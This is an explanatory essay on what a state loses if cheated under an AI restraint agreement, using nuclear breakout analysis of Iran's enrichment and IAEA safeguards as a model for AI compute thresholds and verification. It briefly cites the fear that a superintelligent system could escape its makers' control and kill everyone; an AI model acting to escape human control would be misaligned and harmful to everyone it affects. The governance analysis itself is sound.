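# The Cost of Being Cheated Under an Agreement to Restrain AI

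## What it means to be cheated under an AI agreement

A restraint agreement is a deal between states to halt, cap or slow the development of more capable AI. Its supporters usually want more time for research on keeping such systems under control or for governments to prepare for them. As with an arms control treaty, the risk is that one party may sign, secretly continue development and gain an advantage over the party that kept its word.

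Suppose two states with equally advanced AI both promise to stop developing it on 1 January. One stops, but the other moves some chips and a few dozen good researchers to an undeclared site and keeps going. How much the honest state has lost a year later depends on how fast the hidden project advances with those resources, when anyone notices, and how long the honest state needs to act and then catch up. It also depends on whether the hidden project reaches something decisive first.

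The case is hypothetical, because as of December 2026 no agreement between the United States and China restrains frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. The two governments do talk, but their talks have not limited what either country may build. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing of advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese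 readout referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Chips, training runs and methods

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that goes through huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. "Compute" means both these operations and the chips that perform them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

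An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second of the kind that training needs. If it sustains 40 percent of that in practice, a thousand H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP, and sixteen would take about five years.

Both quantities, 10^24 FLOP and sixteen chips, come from a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The upper limit on training is strict, since by the paper's figures the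 Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute.

Capability depends on methods as well as compute. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate, estimated in 2024, at which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. Faster progress would shorten that interval. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

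A covert project, one that secretly breaks the agreement, can cheat with chips, research or both. Research can be easier to hide, because a good idea may fit in a notebook, while chips fill buildings and draw power.

### Finding a violation and stopping it

Verifying an agreement means finding out whether the parties are keeping it. Enforcing it means stopping violations, or making the consequences severe enough that nobody tries. In the MIRI draft, verification consists of tracing chips through the supply chain, watching electricity use, inspecting sites, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offending project.

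Detection and enforcement can each fail while the other works. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recalls that Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, and that the other parties knew but lacked the will to respond effectively. Better inspectors would not have helped there, but even a government willing to act can do nothing about a project it has not found.

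A violation that the other side eventually answers passes through six points:

1. The cheater starts. The first breach may be a forbidden training run or forbidden research, or it may come earlier, when the cheater leaves chips out of its declaration.
2. A first sign appears that an outsider could observe, such as a warehouse with an odd electricity bill, or an unapproved method in the code of a monitored training run.
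3. The other side obtains convincing evidence.
4. Its leaders decide what to do.
5. The response takes effect. Either the covert project stops, or the honest state has its own frontier programme running again, or both.
6. The honest state draws level.

The detection lag is the time from the start of the cheating to convincing evidence of it. The response delay is the time from then to an effective response, including all the arguing in between. Recovery time runs from the honest state's restart until it is level with the cheater again.

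The detection lag depends on who has to find the evidence convincing. An intelligence service may be sure after one satellite image and one intercepted call. A cabinet will want more before it abandons a treaty, allies will want more still, and the accused state will have an innocent explanation ready. An inspection system that picks up signs of cheating quickly but takes a year to produce proof has a long detection lag, however good its sensors.

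### What exactly the honest state loses

"Falling behind" here can mean the capability gap itself, the time needed to close it, or the harm done while it stays open.

Measure capability in months of progress at the speed both states kept up before the agreement. Let C(t) be the cheater's level t months after the halt and H(t) the honest state's. The gap is then

G(t) = C(t) − H(t).

In an illustrative case, one of the two equal states covertly continues at half the old speed. The honest state has convincing evidence after 12 months and restarts at full speed 3 months later. The cheater leads by 6 months of full-speed progress when the evidence arrives and by 7.5 months at the restart.

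How long recovery takes now depends on how fast the cheater keeps working. If the response shuts the covert project down, the honest state needs 7.5 months and catches up in month 22.5. If the project continues at half speed, the gap closes by only half a month each month, so recovery takes 15 months and the honest state is behind until month 30. If the cheater, once exposed, drops the secrecy and returns to full speed, the gap stays at 7.5 months for as long as both sides keep the same pace.

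Harm is harder to quantify. If h is the harm per month, the total is the sum of h over all the months in which the cheater is ahead. But h is not simply proportional to the gap. Depending on the level of capability, a seven-month lead might bring somewhat better software and some stolen secrets, or the means to disable a rival's defences. A decisive lead is one large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, before they can respond. If the cheater gains such a lead, the sum has no natural end, because the honest state may never get the chance to recover.

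Some of the harm depends on C(t), the level the covert project has reached, rather than on the gap. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligent system would escape its makers' control and kill everyone, including the cheater's own population. The honest state would face that danger even if it were only a week behind.

The loss from being cheated depends on what it is compared with. Let K be the value, to the honest state, of an agreement that everyone kept, R the value of having raced all along, and V the value of having been cheated. The loss is K − V compared with the kept agreement and R − V compared with the race. These differ by K − R, which is how much better the agreement would have been than racing had it held. Someone who expects a race to end in catastrophe sets R very low, so R − V may well be negative, meaning that the cheated state is still better off than if it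 had raced. Someone who expects to win the race sets R high and sees a large loss in the same violation. Switching baselines partway through an argument can therefore change its conclusion.

A state that starts ahead takes longer to overtake. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the honest state in the example starts with that six-month lead, the covert project, at half speed, needs 12 months to draw level. This interval is the overtaking time. At the restart in month 15, the honest state is only 1.5 months behind, but it has still lost 7.5 months of relative position compared with a kept agreement or a race in which both sides held their pace. How serious that loss is depends on how much the lead was worth.

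### Halts, ceilings and caps

What cheating gains also depends on what the parties promised.

Under a halt, nobody may develop more capable AI. Any progress a covert project makes therefore puts it further ahead of the honest state, which cannot close the gap without leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft is a halt of this kind. It limits training runs and also bans research that would make general AI more capable, because if only one were restricted, progress would continue through the other.

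A capability ceiling lets everyone advance up to an agreed level, perhaps just short of systems that can automate AI research. A state that was behind can catch up legally, so it has less to gain by hiding, at least until it reaches the ceiling. Honest developers stay in practice and can restart sooner. The main weakness is that inspectors would have to measure what a model can do, which is much harder than counting chips, and they cannot test a model they have never seen.

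A compute cap limits the size of training runs but not research. Suppose a cheater trains one model at ten times the cap and then stops. With methods improving threefold a year, honest developers would match that model in about two years while staying under the cap. If the cheater instead keeps training at ten times the cap and uses the same published methods, it keeps its lead. The cap also weakens as methods improve, because each year a more capable model fits under it and a covert project needs fewer chips to reach a given level. After two years at the threefold rate, work that once took sixteen chips would take two, too few for any inspector to find.

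### Would Beijing sign in order to cheat?

Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored it, much as Germany cheated after Versailles and the Soviet Union cheated during the Cold War. The second is that China is behind, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They consider verification "almost impossible" and want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools unilaterally, while developing AI as fast as it can.

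Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is weaker than their argument about motive. They observe that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change an inspector could see. That is true, but inspectors enforcing a limit on training would only need to find the chips and check whether they are training new models. They reply that computing time, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped either, and they point to smuggling. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. That case is evidence about export controls, which give the exporter no inspectors in the country where the chips end up. It is relevant to an agreement only because a government could leave smuggled chips out of its declaration. But Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, which extends to cloud access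 and to chips already sold, would need much of the same tracking as an agreement.

Scher and colleagues likewise design their inspections on the expectation that each government will assume the other is hiding chips. They argue that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, could stop a violator before it built superintelligence. But they concede that the political will does not exist yet, and that it is hard to predict how well the measures would work against a covert state project. Because their draft leaves existing chips in place, a state that decided to defy it might move quickly towards superintelligence. The time it would need to get there is called the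 breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear analysis. Scrapping the chips and the factories might stretch it to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

Much of this disagreement is about what Chinese leaders believe. If they come to think that superintelligence would probably kill them too, cheating looks like a bad choice. If they see it as the greatest source of power available, the incentive to cheat is as strong as Dodge and Hochberg say. But even if Beijing would certainly cheat, a slow project that inspectors find within months would gain little, and we can't infer from the precedents of Versailles and the Soviet treaties how fast a hidden AI project would run.

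One of their historical points does bear on the size of the loss. They write that arms treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a party that broke the rules went on learning. A state that stops frontier research could likewise lose track of what a small hidden project can do. It would then be slower to recognise the signs of one and to rebuild its own programme afterwards.

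## How nuclear analysts measure breakout

Governments have worried for decades about cheating on nuclear agreements, and for Iran they came to express much of that worry as a single number, breakout time. Analysts use the term to mean the time Iran would need, after deciding to try, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It does not include the additional time needed to turn that uranium into a bomb.

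Other states can stop the attempt in time only if the detection lag and the response delay together are shorter than the breakout time.

### One bomb's worth of uranium

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 as highly enriched.

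Analysts use the IAEA's "significant quantity" as the amount of material for one bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Because the 25 kg covers only the uranium-235, a significant quantity of uranium weighs 27.8 kg at 90 percent enrichment and 41.7 kg at 60 percent. Fortune (2025) gave a matching figure of about 42 kg per bomb for Iran's 60 percent uranium. Some analysts count 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in total as enough for one bomb, about a tenth less than the IAEA does.

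The significant quantity is larger than the minimum a bomb requires, though people often confuse the two. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it allows for losses in manufacture, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers too small.

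### Separative work

Most enrichment plants use centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect many of them in groups called cascades. They measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). A centrifuge's output is the number of SWU it delivers in a year.

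The effort needed depends on the feed, the product and the waste. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of x_F, x_P and x_T, the separative work is

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Making 27.8 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 4,700 SWU if the waste contains 0.4 percent uranium-235, and 5,400 SWU if it contains 0.3 percent. Analysts usually use 5,000 as a round figure.

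Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove 965 of the other 993. Going from 20 to 60 percent means removing about 23 more, and going from 60 to 90 percent only about four. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the proportions are similar. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the work of reaching 20 percent at about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade. A state that holds a stock of partly enriched uranium therefore starts its breakout with much of the work already done.

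### Where "about a year" came from

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Before the talks, Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of material within weeks or a few months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to raise that time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. To do this, they limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1. Iran also could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level.

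The simplest version of the calculation divides the work by the capacity. With N centrifuges that each deliver s SWU a year,

breakout time = W / (N × s) = 5,000 / (5,060 × 1) ≈ 0.99 years.

The least certain input is s. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson compared the competing estimates in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. The United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine. Iran used 0.66, which would lengthen the breakout time from a year to eighteen months. But a remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation implied 1.3 after unit conversion, and from that figure Heinonen and Henderson thought the true breakout time might be seven or eight months.

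Simple division gives nine months at 1.3 SWU per machine, but the permitted stock shortens that. The 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, and enriching that much to 3.67 percent takes roughly 900 SWU, which Iran would already have done. The remaining 4,100 SWU would take seven and a half months at 1.3 SWU per machine and just under ten months at 1.0. The official estimate of twelve months did count the stock, so it presumably also allowed for delays from rearranging the cascades, machine breakdowns and wasted material. "About a year" was a reasonable round figure, but one could always argue for two or three months more or less.

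Critics also asked about the centrifuges Iran would take out of service but keep. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, found it "laughable" that a cheating Iran would leave some 14,000 of them in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use them but argues that installing them would take time. Iran had installed about 5,000 machines and then 6,000 in its two fastest years, and inspectors would hardly overlook the installation of another 13,000. The Brookings piece also defends the figure of 1 SWU, arguing that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and so had little reason to run its machines below their true capacity.

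### What a stock of 60 percent uranium does to the clock

The United States left the deal in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran exceeded its limits step by step. By June 2020 it held more than a tonne of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. It later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a level for which it had no convincing civilian need.

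The effect is easiest to see with the centrifuges held constant. The table shows how long the 5,060 centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal would take to produce one significant quantity, assuming that each provides 1 SWU a year and that setup takes no time. The last row also assumes that the plant recovers about 95 percent of the uranium-235.

| Starting material | Work remaining | Time |
|---|---|---|
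| Natural uranium | 5,000 SWU | 12 months |
| Natural uranium plus the 300 kg the deal allowed | 4,100 SWU | 10 months |
| Enough 20 percent uranium | about 500 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Enough 60 percent uranium | about 80 SWU | 6 days |

Iran had far more capacity than that by 2025. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) put its installed centrifuges at 58,800 SWU a year, more than eleven times what the deal allowed for enrichment. Even starting from natural uranium, those machines could in principle have enriched enough for one bomb in about a month. With the 275 kg of 60 percent uranium Iran held that February, Albright and colleagues estimated that a single plant, Fordow, could make the first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in less than a week and enough for seven bombs in three weeks. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also estimated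 "probably less than one week" in May, Just Security reported. By then the stock had grown to 409 kg.

A determined state might not need to enrich uranium beyond 60 percent. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), 60 percent uranium can be used directly in a nuclear explosive, and 40 kg would be enough for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core. By the usual count of significant quantities, Iran had held that much for years, so on this view its breakout time was already zero.

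### Inspecting often enough

The IAEA makes a related estimate to decide how often to inspect each site that holds nuclear material. It estimates the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the state has already built all the facilities it needs, tested the processes on dummy parts and prepared the rest of the bomb. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA reasons that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, and it bases its "timeliness goals" on this.

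| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals concern what the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. A state can also take a little at a time, and inspectors then have to find the loss in the plant's accounts. They plan their sampling to give a 90 percent chance of detection when they want high assurance and 20 percent when they accept low assurance, and they usually keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent.

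For the most dangerous materials, the goal is longer than the time it is supposed to match. A fully prepared state could empty a store of highly enriched uranium the day after an inspection and have its metal parts a week or more before the inspectors returned. Even where the two periods match, inspectors might discover the theft only when the parts were nearly complete, leaving no time to respond. The IAEA can inspect more often if it sees the need, and it obtained Iran's permission for stronger safeguards at Fordow when production of 60 percent enriched uranium jumped there. It may inspect less often if it is satisfied that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

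### From material to a weapon

After enriching the uranium, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the explosives and other components, and probably fit the weapon on a missile. Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. The Arms Control Association cites former American officials who thought it would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that estimated six months for the material but two years for the bomb. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* gives as little as ten days for the material, but several months to more than a year for a warhead on a delivery system.

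Analysts time the production of the material because they can see it being made. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment needs large plants and produces emissions that sensors can pick up, whereas a team can build the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Once the material has left for such a laboratory, outsiders may have no further reliable warning. A state can also shorten the extra year by doing much of the weapon work beforehand.

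The disagreement about Iran in 2025 was mostly about this later stage. CBS News reported that American agencies judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme halted in 2003. Albright and colleagues wrote the same month that work on the weapon was advancing out of the inspectors' sight. Both accepted that the uranium could be ready very soon.

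### Open breakout and sneak-out

All of these figures describe an open breakout, in which a state uses its declared plants and tries to finish before anyone stops it. In a sneak-out, it works in secret, usually at sites it has not declared. Allison and Herzog, following the political scientist Vipin Narang, call these two strategies sprinting and hiding. They add a third, hedging, in which a state builds up its capabilities under a legal civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to build a weapon. States can switch strategies. For example, a state that is hiding may start to sprint if it fears exposure.

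A sneak-out that begins with natural uranium is slow. Iran's advanced centrifuges averaged almost 4 SWU a year each in early 2025, so a hidden cascade of 174 would have delivered about 680 SWU a year and taken more than seven years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. More cascades would shorten this time but make the site larger and easier to find.

If the same cascade started with 60 percent uranium, it would need about six weeks. Albright and colleagues warned that Iran might secretly stockpile centrifuges and later install a few cascades at a hidden plant to finish the enrichment. Such a plan combines the two strategies. Inspectors would probably notice that the uranium had left its declared store, but they wouldn't know where it had gone, so a government that wanted to stop the work would have no target. Limits on declared stocks therefore lengthen the secret route as well as the open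 one, as long as the state cannot hide a stock from the start.

### Objections to the yardstick

Many analysts doubt that anyone would break out for one bomb. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2015) wrote that one bomb's worth of material "wouldn't be much of an achievement". The Brookings piece goes further, calling a single crude device the most precarious thing a state can own, since it invites attack and cannot survive one. A state that wanted several bombs would need more material and would be exposed for longer. This was a good argument under the 2015 limits, when a second bomb would have taken roughly another year. By 2025 it was much weaker, because material for seven bombs would have taken only about two weeks longer to produce than material for one. Analysts can also report the time to several bombs, as Albright and colleagues do.

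Critics also complain that a sensible cheater would avoid the sites inspectors watch. Defenders of the measure largely accept this, and Brookings itself calls a covert programme the greatest danger. They reply that a long breakout time closes the quickest route and pushes the cheater onto a slower one, where intelligence services have more time to find it. But a policy that lengthens breakout time can also make the secret route easier, an effect the breakout calculation leaves out. Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its stored centrifuges, which would have slowed an open breakout. Brookings objected that Iran would then demand a factory for spare machines, and that a legal factory would make illegal production much harder to spot.

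Breakout time also measures a state's capacity, which may tell us little about its intentions. The Arms Control Association observed in 2020 that Iran's breakout time had fallen by half or more in a year with no sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. It also warned that fixating on the number could become a justification for military strikes, which would only delay the programme and might persuade Tehran that it needed a deterrent.

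The calculation also leaves out the other side's willingness to act, a problem the American strategist Fred Iklé raised in 1961. Heinonen and Henderson expected that convincing experts, then political leaders, then other governments of almost any Iranian violation would take several months, even without hidden sites. Breakout time still matters because a year leaves room for all of that, unlike a week. A long breakout time is necessary for an effective response, even though it can't guarantee one. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* set the danger threshold at about four weeks and treated a state that could break out faster as already having a weapons capability. By that standard, Iran had that capability well before the summer of 2025.

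### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the visit did not take place. The United States later joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA 2025).

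The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group of Albright and colleagues, concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. But the Defense Intelligence Agency found in a leaked early assessment that some centrifuges were intact and that the setback amounted to months, though CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* notes that the agency had low confidence in that finding. In September 2025 the Institute left a breakout estimate out of its quarterly analysis for the first time in more than fifteen years. It explained that any figure would have required speculation about which centrifuges had survived and which uranium Iran could still reach.

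At the time of the attacks, Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to a statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. That is about ten significant quantities. The Institute thought that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check.

A second war, from late February to April 2026, made Iran's uranium stocks even harder to verify. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) records that the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran again after 28 February. In June the agency could not report the stocks' size, location or chemical form. The new strikes do not seem to have destroyed them. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program,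 sources say* quotes an analyst who believed that Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency did not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan was or whether it contained nuclear material.

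The breakout formula still holds, but outsiders no longer have the numbers to put into it. If Iran can get to a tenth of its 60 percent enriched uranium and has one working cascade of advanced centrifuges at a secret site, it might need about six weeks to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. If it has no working centrifuges, it would first have to build some. The number of centrifuges was uncertain even before the war, because in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal. The IAEA has since said that it cannot reconstruct how many Iran made afterwards.

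## What breakout would mean for AI

The division behind nuclear breakout time, work remaining over capacity, also works for training an AI model. If a dangerous model takes F operations to train, and a state has N chips that each sustain s operations a second, then

breakout time = F / (N × s).

At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Analysts can disagree about s, the speed of each chip, as they did about Iran's centrifuges. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, estimate that sixteen H100s would take two years rather than five to reach 10^24 FLOP, because they assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. Inspectors can count N, the number of chips, at least for declared chips. The main difficulty is that nobody knows F, the amount of computing a dangerous AI takes, whereas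 the IAEA can say roughly how much uranium a bomb takes.

### Is there an AI equivalent of 25 kilograms?

The easiest candidate to write into a treaty is an amount of training compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use compute as a stand-in.

The right threshold keeps falling. After four years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, sixteen chips could do in nine days what would now take them two years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), another MIRI paper, warns that such progress may limit what controls on compute can achieve. The MIRI draft bans the research behind this progress. It also lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, before the United States and China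 have to agree. But capability can also rise without any training, if somebody finds a better way to prompt an old model.

A number of chips is no better as a fixed quantity, because chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Each new bomb needs another 25 kg of uranium, but a chip that has trained one model can train another or run the first. A limit on chips therefore restricts how fast a state can train, but a state willing to wait can still do a large run on a small cluster. The finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy for almost nothing, so one successful run gives a state as many working copies as it has chips to run them on. Many nuclear analysts doubted that a state would break out for a single bomb, but that doubt doesn't carry over to AI.

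Governments care most about capability itself. The nuclear comparison is weakest here because AI systems improve by degrees, whereas a bomb core must reach a critical mass to sustain an explosive chain reaction. The closest equivalent in AI would be automated AI research. Once AI systems can improve AI, each generation might speed up the next, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. But research is automated task by task, and it is hard to say which task's automation would set off this process.

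An agreement that relied on capability tests might also run out of useful ones just as models approached the limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems scored about 20 percent on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and near the maximum fifteen months later. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached the upper end of what the evaluation group METR could measure with its existing tasks. METR says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

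Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows, so the limit would also cover gains from better pretraining methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A cheater could stop at the agreed loss and put its effort into that stage. Both men have in mind limits that companies adopt for themselves, and rival states would try much harder to exploit this gap.

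Limits on capability face the same problem in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), these include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers banning systems that can copy themselves unaided, carry out serious cyberattacks or do much of today's mental work, but notes that nobody has a definition of such levels that would survive a party trying to get round it. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

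### What the draft agreements would forbid

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development, four of which set numerical limits. These four are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits on processing speed into H100s, counting each H100 as 10^15 operations a second. The last column shows how long 100,000 H100s at 40 percent use would take to reach the amount of computation each proposal bans.

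| Draft | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on speed | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 7 hours |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100, ban above 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000, ban above 100,000 | 9.5 months |

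The same training run can be a serious violation under one draft and allowed under another. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would break only the MIRI limit. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would break the first two bans in the table, but it would violate the other two drafts only if the developer had no licence. The MIRI draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

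Regulations have used similar thresholds for milder purposes. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the short-lived US AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A treaty that banned training at that level would stop a whole industry, not just a few giant projects.

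The two bans at 10^27 FLOP look loose by comparison. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply points out that the strongest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. Still, a developer with a licence could use ten times the compute of many frontier models without breaking a 10^27 ban. If dangerous capabilities take less compute than the ban allows, a state could reach them without cheating.

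### Open breakout with declared chips

A state that breaks out openly already has the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the world's stock is equivalent to about 20 million H100s and that the leading American developers together use less than half of it. The rest is used for other work, much of which a government could interrupt.

A slowdown would leave even more chips available. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and uses 51 percent to serve customers. Moving those chips back to research would mostly require new software and instructions, so days or weeks seems a fair guess. Engineers could slow this down by modifying chips so that they can run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes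 Dean and Larsen, wants companies to prepare such modifications.

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, attribute about 1.1 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. If each matched an H100 and all of them worked together, they would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days and one of 10^27 in less than four weeks. A real project would take longer because the chips sit in different places, first attempts fail, and researchers need many smaller experiments before they commit to a large run. Even if all this multiplied the computing needed tenfold, the 10^26 FLOP run would still take less than a month.

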